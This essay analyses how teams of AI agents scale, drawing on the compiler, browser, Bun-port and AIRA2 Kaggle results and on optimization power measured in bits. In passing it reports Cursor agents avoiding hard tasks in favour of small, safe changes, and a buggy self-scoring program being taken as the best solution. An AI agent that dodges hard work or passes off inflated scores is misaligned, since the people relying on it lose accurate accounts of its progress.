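Cognition also let a small, fast model ask a stronger one for help, but this worked less well at first because the small model was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. Pairing strong models from different companies worked better, with each taking the subtasks it was best at. Yan still considers large groups of agents that negotiate freely with one another "mostly a distraction".

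### Three large programs

Yan also noted that the most impressive demonstrations of large teams had a simple goal that a program could check, unlike most real software. The table compares two of the projects he had in mind, a compiler and a web browser, with a later one.

| | C compiler | Web browser | Port of Bun to Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | hundreds | 64 during translation |
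| Time | two weeks | about a week | 11 days |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | over 1 million lines | over 1 million lines |
| Division of work | each agent picks its own task | planners assign tasks to workers | one file at a time |
| Main check | existing test suites and another compiler | a judge agent after each cycle | Bun's existing test suite |

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Carlini described having Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler without internet access. There was no lead agent. Each agent claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder, so that no other agent would start on it. It then did the work and merged its changes with everyone else's, and a fresh agent replaced it.

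The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler. A line of code is usually about a dozen tokens, which suggests most of the compute went into thinking, testing and rewriting.

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could choose a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and gave only a random selection to the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so agents could look for different bugs in different files.

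The resulting compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, but the code it generates is slower than GCC's with optimizations off. By the end, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, was generally impressed by the code. There was no single-agent run for comparison. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely write a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that couldn't compile any large real project, so the better model probably mattered at least as much as the number of agents.

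Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried much larger teams, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. At first, twenty equal agents reserved tasks through a shared file. Agents kept their reservations too long or failed to release them, and the twenty worked at about the speed of two or three. A looser system removed the waiting, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Assigning some agents to plan and others to carry out single tasks solved most of these problems, and hundreds of agents then wrote a web browser.

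According to Plushcap's summary, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Cursor first tried to build the browser with a single agent, but the task overwhelmed it. The summary gives no budget for that attempt, so the failure doesn't show what one agent could do with the trillions of tokens that Cursor reports using.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents write code and others review it.

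He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, which produced a written guide for the other agents. Then he tested the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

Two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies, 16 per copy. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days. None of it compiled at first, and fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours.

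Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests, with a million checks, could run on the new version. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's Claude Code program, which suggests that the new version is in use on many people's computers.

Sumner compares the port with a small team of engineers working for a year, not with one agent given the same number of tokens. In both the port and the compiler project, the agents could also compare their work with an older program that already behaved correctly. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well agent teams build new software, where people still have to decide what it should do.

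### Wall-clock time

A comparison at equal tokens doesn't account for wall-clock time, the time from the start of a job to its end. The compiler took 16 agents two weeks, so one agent working at the same speed would have needed up to 32 weeks, or about seven months. The actual time would be somewhat shorter, because a single agent wouldn't have to merge other agents' changes or repeat their work.

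Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, gives the most that extra agents can save. If a share s of the work has to happen one step at a time, n agents finish faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Cursor's twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three, which implies that s, the fraction of the work that can't be done in parallel, was between about 30% and 47%. If s is 37%, a team of any size can work at most 2.7 times as fast as one agent. When all 16 of Carlini's agents were stuck on the same kernel bug, s was close to 100%. Cursor's planners and Carlini's use of GCC both lowered s, which made the agents useful without making any of them more capable.

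Anthropic reports that running subagents in parallel, and letting each use three or more tools at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. With 15 searches at once, that tenfold speedup would require s, the share of the work that must be done in sequence, to be below 4%, which is plausible for unrelated searches. The comparison is with earlier agents that searched one step at a time, so the two versions may well have used similar numbers of tokens. But a single agent can also run several searches at once, so some of the speedup doesn't require a team.

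Speed can determine whether a project happens. Sumner had ruled out a manual rewrite because it would have stopped bug fixes and new features for a year. Speed alone isn't frontier extension, though, since a chain of single agents could eventually do the same work.

### Trading agents for hours

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) measured how a research system's results depend on the number of agents and the time they get. They tested it on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Each agent has its own GPU for training models. A controller keeps a shared collection of programs. When an agent is free, the controller gives it one of the better programs to improve or, 15% of the time, two to combine.

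The score is a percentile rank, the share of other contest entries that the system beats. The table shows the average with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

| System | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

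The last two rows use the same number of GPU-hours (GPUs multiplied by the hours each one runs). Eight agents that started from scratch each time levelled off at about the score one agent reached in 72 hours. Agents that built on one another's programs scored 10.8 points higher by then. This is some of the best evidence that sharing work improves results more than independent attempts do.

The gain over a single agent is smaller at equal GPU-hours because the single agent also builds on its own earlier programs. Eight agents led by 3.1 points after 24 total GPU-hours, 5.2 after 96 and 7.5 after 144. The comparison holds GPU time equal but not tokens, so either side may have used more tokens.

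These gains also depend on a reliable score. In the standard setup, a separate program tests every solution on data whose answers the agents can't see. When eight agents measured their own results instead, they scored 56.8 after 24 hours, no better than one agent with the standard setup, and 56.3 after 72 hours. In one case, a bug made an agent's program report a perfect score regardless of its predictions, and the search treated that program as the best solution.

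Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the score P of N agents after t hours:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The fitted values α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854 reproduce the table when the logarithms are base 10. For eight agents working for three hours, the formula gives g = 1.48 and P = 59.6, close to the measured 59.9. By the same formula, one agent would need about 36 hours to reach that score, 12 times as long.

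Someone with a fixed budget of C GPU-hours can run many agents briefly or a few for longer. Since N × t is fixed, so is βN × γt, and the product of the two logarithms is largest when βN and γt are equal. That gives

N = √(γC/β)

With 24 GPU-hours, the best choice is about four agents for six hours each. The formula predicts a score of 61.0 for this team and 57.4 for one agent running for 24 hours, a gain of 3.6 points in a quarter of the time. If the budget doubles, the number of agents and the hours per agent should each grow by a factor of about 1.4.

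The formula assumes that the score approaches 100 with enough agents or enough time, so it can't show whether a single agent has a lower ceiling. It also predicts that going from four agents to eight adds about four points at both 24 and 72 hours, but the measured scores barely changed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that the preference for more agents is specific to their design, in which agents explore separately and the controller keeps the best results.

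With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, eight agents reached 71.7 after three hours and 81.5 after 24. To predict the results of eight agents, the researchers kept β and refitted the other two values on runs with one or two agents. The typical error was 3.6 points. The new γ is 0.481, because this model improves quickly in the first few hours and then levels off. The formula now recommends two agents instead of four for 24 GPU-hours, and eight instead of 18 for 576 GPU-hours, which is enough to run eight agents for three days.

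## Does optimization power add up across agents?

To say that a thousand agents have a thousand times the problem-solving power of one, someone needs a unit for problem-solving. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, and find the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Its optimization power, in bits, is

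−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. A quarter of the outcomes are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves that share, so a one-in-a-thousand outcome scores about 10 bits and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20.

An optimization power score depends on whose preferences rank the outcomes. A correct but slow program scores well if the ranking is by correctness and badly if it is by speed. The score also depends on a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome without the optimizer.

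The score of the million-move Towers of Hanoi solution depends heavily on the reference. Almost every position allows three legal moves, so compared with random legal moves the solution scores about 1.7 million bits. Compared with one agent that writes out all the moves in a single attempt and gets 1% wrong, it scores about 15,000 bits. Compared with an agent that can write a short program to solve the puzzle, it scores almost nothing. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the program has to find good moves in every game.

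One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that choosing the reference distribution is basically the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a measure of difficulty must already include how likely tacos are in each place. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems.

For teams, the most useful reference is the set of answers that one agent would give, because it can be estimated by running the agent repeatedly. The bits then measure how far the team improves on one agent, but not how much compute the improvement took. As an early commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected, the formula doesn't include the number of trials. A thousand agents working for an hour would get the same score as one agent working for a thousand hours if they reached the same outcome. Bits can therefore add up across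 a team even when it has no advantage over a single agent with the same compute.

Yudkowsky's post doesn't apply the measure to teams, but the definition is enough to work out what different ways of combining agents should gain.

### Many attempts at the same task

Suppose N agents each make one independent attempt, and a perfect checker picks the best. For any attempt, let u be the share of one agent's answers that are at least as good. If no two answers are equally good, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an attempt scores more than x bits with probability 2^(−x). The best attempt scores less than x only if all N do, which has probability (1 − 2^(−x))^N. The expected score of the best attempt is therefore

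∫ [1 − (1 − 2^(−x))^N] dx, for x from 0 to infinity

Substituting v = 1 − 2^(−x) changes this to the integral of (1 + v + v² + … + v^(N−1)) / ln 2, for v from 0 to 1. The terms integrate to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which gives

H_N / ln 2, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

| Agents | Expected score of the best attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 bits |
| 10 | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 7.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.8 bits |
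| 1,000,000 | 20.8 bits |

Even without selection, a single attempt scores 1.4 bits on average, because a few lucky attempts score highly. Measured against that baseline, a thousand agents gain 9.4 bits. Once the team is large, each doubling adds about one bit, so going from one thousand agents to two thousand adds about as much as going from one million to two million.

Many tasks have only two outcomes, solved or unsolved. If one agent succeeds with probability p, a solution counts as log₂(1/p) bits of optimization power, which is the most a team can score. If p is zero, adding more copies of the agent won't help.

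Each doubling of the attempts on a benchmark brings problems about one bit harder within reach, so the gain in solved problems depends on how many problems of that difficulty the benchmark has. GPT-5's shrinking gains on FrontierMath suggest that the benchmark has few problems just beyond the model's reach and many far beyond it. The roughly constant gains that Brown and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in samples suggest a more even spread of difficulty.

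The very small effective team sizes measured for thirty agents are consistent with this formula. Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish throughput, the accuracy that more samples add under a given way of combining them, from redundancy, the shrinking amount of independent evidence that each interacting agent adds. Redundancy limits what an average or a vote can gain. A checker needs only one good attempt, so more samples can help it even when their results are highly correlated across a benchmark, if the correlation arises only because some questions are harder than others. But if the agents copy one another's answers, the checker has fewer distinct attempts to choose from.

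### Tasks that split into parts

If a task has two independent halves and the team gets a one-in-a-thousand result on each, only one pair in a million is at least as good on both. The probabilities multiply, so the bits add, giving about 20 bits for the whole task. The team would need about a million attempts to get a result this good by sampling whole solutions, but only about two thousand by sampling each half separately.

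That total assumes that a rival solution has to match both halves. Usually a better first half can make up for a worse second one, so more solutions count as equally good. If the quality of the whole depends on the product of the two shares, about 15 solutions in a million are at least as good, and the score is 16 bits instead of 20. Bits from separate parts still accumulate, but the total is somewhat less than their sum.

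Dividing a task among agents can produce much larger gains than selecting the best of their attempts. The table shows the gains when 1,000 agents are divided among different numbers of independent parts, each with its own perfect checker. Gains are relative to one unselected attempt at every part, and another solution counts as at least as good only if it matches every part.

| Parts | Agents per part | Total gain |
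|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.4 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 60 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 278 bits |

The result depends on checking each part separately. If the checker can judge only whole solutions, the thousand agents are only making a thousand attempts at one task. Epoch AI's ten-step toy problem shows the same dependence on a checker that confirms each step. A single agent could collect the same bits by working through the parts in turn, so the formula alone supports dividing the work, but it supports using a team only to save time.

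Dividing a task among agents helps less when its parts depend on one another. When Carlini's 16 agents all hit the same kernel bug, they were making 16 attempts at one part, which by the formula adds only 3.4 bits over a single attempt. The Minecraft crafting tasks could not be usefully divided.

Agents can also divide a task over time. Suppose they choose the best of a hundred attempts and all start from it in the next round. If further improvements are as easy to find as before, the second round adds as many bits as the first. In practice, improvements usually get harder to find, but agents that start from scratch lose all the earlier bits. This plausibly explains why the eight agents that shared nothing in the Kaggle experiment levelled off below the eight that built on one another's programs.

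Hambardzumyan and colleagues report percentile ranks, which can be converted to bits by using the other contest entries as the reference. After 72 hours, one agent's rank corresponds to about 1.5 bits, and that of eight agents sharing programs to about 2.1. Eight agents running on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 83.1% of entries, which is about 2.6 bits. These values are rough because the ranks are averages over 30 contests. They suggest that switching the eight-agent system to the better model added almost as many bits as going from one agent to eight.

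Even with sharing, the eight agents started slightly behind the single agent at equal GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to the time spent building a varied collection of programs. They suggest that the variety later kept the search from getting stuck, which is more likely when a single agent improves its own work.

### Votes and agreement

A vote among many agents returns the model's most common answer. If one agent gives that answer with probability q, then answers at least as good have a total probability of at least q, so the vote can't score more than −log₂ q bits. When q is 0.4, the limit is 1.3 bits, whether there are ten voters or ten million. The vote can score higher when the right answer is rare but still wins because the wrong answers are split among many alternatives. A right answer that wins after appearing 5% of the time scores 4.3 bits.

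Voting can also lose bits. If each agent is right 30% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a right answer is worth 1.7 bits and a wrong one zero. A single attempt averages 0.5 bits, but a large vote averages almost zero because it nearly always picks the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues measured the same loss on questions where GPT-3.5-Turbo usually gave a wrong verdict.

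Small gains from voting can add up over many steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, if one agent gets 99% of its moves right, a correct move is worth only 0.0145 bits, but voting over about a million moves yields the 15,000 bits mentioned above. The gain comes from dividing the task into moves that one agent already gets right almost every time, since a thousand more voters on each move would add nearly nothing.

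Debate is harder to classify because it changes the answers that agents would give. The expected-belief argument of Choi and colleagues implies that debate adds no bits of optimization power in expectation on a right-or-wrong question unless agents recognise good arguments.

### What a flawed checker can add

If a checker passes every correct attempt and 1% of wrong ones, selecting with it can make a correct answer at most 100 times as likely, a gain of 6.6 bits, however many agents there are. To use the 20.8 bits that a million attempts could provide, a pass-or-fail checker would have to accept fewer than one wrong attempt in a million.

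A checker that gives scores usually doesn't put a fixed limit on optimization power, but random error in the scores reduces what each doubling of the team adds. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a bell curve and the checker's error has the same spread. Choosing the best of a thousand attempts would give about 10.7 bits of optimization power with a perfect checker and 6.5 with the noisy one. With a million attempts, the values are 20.7 and 11.7. The noise therefore cuts the gain from the extra attempts roughly in half, from 10 bits to 5.2.

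This assumes that extreme errors are as rare as extreme quality. If a checker occasionally gives a worthless answer a perfect score, a larger search is more likely to find such an answer, so adding agents can make the result worse. Something like this happened when a bug made one of the Kaggle programs report a perfect score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that, even with a separate scoring program, choosing the final submission by its true test score would have gained about another 4 percentile points after 24 hours. Going from four agents to eight gained only 0.6 points.

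### Arguments from the number of AI agents

Several arguments about advanced AI depend on the number of agents. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. He thought such systems would do best on problems that split into parts that can be solved in parallel and checked separately, the conditions under which bits of optimization add. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He concluded that this many copies could be dangerous even if none were smarter than a person.

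Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the argument to AI research. They estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words per second. With 100 times as much training compute, the best model size grows about tenfold, and the larger amount of compute can therefore run about ten times as many copies. They expect many millions of copies within a few years, and conclude that automated researchers could do as much work as millions of top human researchers. By comparison, they estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research today.

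They caution that the first systems able to do this work might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expect falling costs to remove this limit soon afterwards.

Their toy model of the feedback also assumes that work adds up, so if one AI writes one paper a month, two AIs write two. When the AIs have written enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient and the same hardware can run twice as many AIs. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. The model leaves out the possibility that two copies write the same paper.

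Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include a discount for parallel work. In their model, the pace of software progress is proportional to research input raised to the power λ, which they set at 0.6. Research input combines AI researchers' labour with compute for experiments, and they attribute half of software progress to each. If compute stays fixed, the exponent on labour falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

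If the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ, and λ is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 23% faster, and a thousand times as many make it about eight times as fast. Davidson and Houlden consider values of λ from 0.15 to 0.6, for which a thousandfold increase makes progress between 3 and 63 times as fast. They write that they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

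The team calculations suggest why it is hard to pin down. If research divided perfectly into independent projects, λ would be 1. If every copy tried the same project and a checker kept the best result, the gain would grow only with the logarithm of their number, which is slower than any fixed power. If the copies voted, extra ones would soon add nothing. A single exponent has to average over all of these, and the mix probably changes as the number of copies grows and the easily divided work runs out. (The comparison is loose, because the pace of research isn't measured in bits.)

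Progress keeps accelerating only if another parameter, r, is above 1. This parameter is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2. With r at 1.2 and an exponent of 0.3, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

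Eth and Davidson estimated r from the pace of past software progress and the growth in the number of human researchers. Those researchers had different educations, worked in different places and pursued different ideas. Copies of one model may duplicate one another's work more often, in which case the estimate would be too high for them. The experiments on correlated errors and on the variety of ideas that teams produce give some reason to expect more duplication, although none measured research progress.

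The agents in these scenarios also become faster and more capable as their numbers grow. Davidson and Houlden describe a software intelligence explosion in which an AI company goes from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. If ability stayed the same and all of them attempted one task with a perfect checker, the thousandfold increase in numbers would add about ten bits of optimization power. Most of the difference between the two groups would probably come from what each researcher could do.

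### Replies from both sides

The best defence of arguments that rely on the number of agents is that equal-compute comparisons don't test them. Karnofsky, and Eth and Davidson, claim that there will be far more compute than one agent could use. A single agent can't absorb a million times its usual budget, because its context fills up, its thinking levels off well before the limit, and its writing speed is limited. If the alternative is to leave the compute idle, a team with poor returns is still worth running. A million copies that accomplished as much as 50 good researchers would be very inefficient but might still matter a great deal.

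Benchmark teams may also be a bad model of future ones. Much of the evidence against debate and large teams comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answering short questions, where every agent already has all the information it needs and there is little work to divide. AI research consists of many experiments, and their results give agents information that none of them had before. The port of Bun to Rust could also be divided by file and tested. An experiment with thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B is almost no evidence of how a thousand future agents would do on such work.

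Future copies may also coordinate better than the teams tested so far, which mostly exchange text. Davidson and Houlden suggest that AI systems could share their internal activations directly, and guess that better coordination could make learning 3 to 10 times more efficient. Eth and Davidson point out that an AI could work out a plan and then copy itself to carry it out, so every worker would start with the same full understanding. This would avoid many of the losses that occur when agents in a chain hand work to each other, though it would also make the workers more alike.

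Sceptics can answer that more capable models don't clearly make better teams. Models that reason before answering make more similar mistakes, accurate models from different companies share more errors, and the GPT-5 models were no better than much smaller ones at combining facts divided among agents. On FrontierMath and the Erdős problems, switching models helped with problems that repeated attempts hadn't solved. The large software projects had no single-agent run with the same budget for comparison, and the most impressive ones started with a reliable test suite or an older program to copy.

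Research often lacks such a check. An experiment on a small model may not show whether a new training method will work on a large one, and testing it on a large model takes compute that all the agents have to share. Someone also has to decide which ideas are worth testing. If checking is what limits progress, a million extra agents would mostly add untested ideas, and the agents' value would depend on how well they could rank those ideas without running the experiments.
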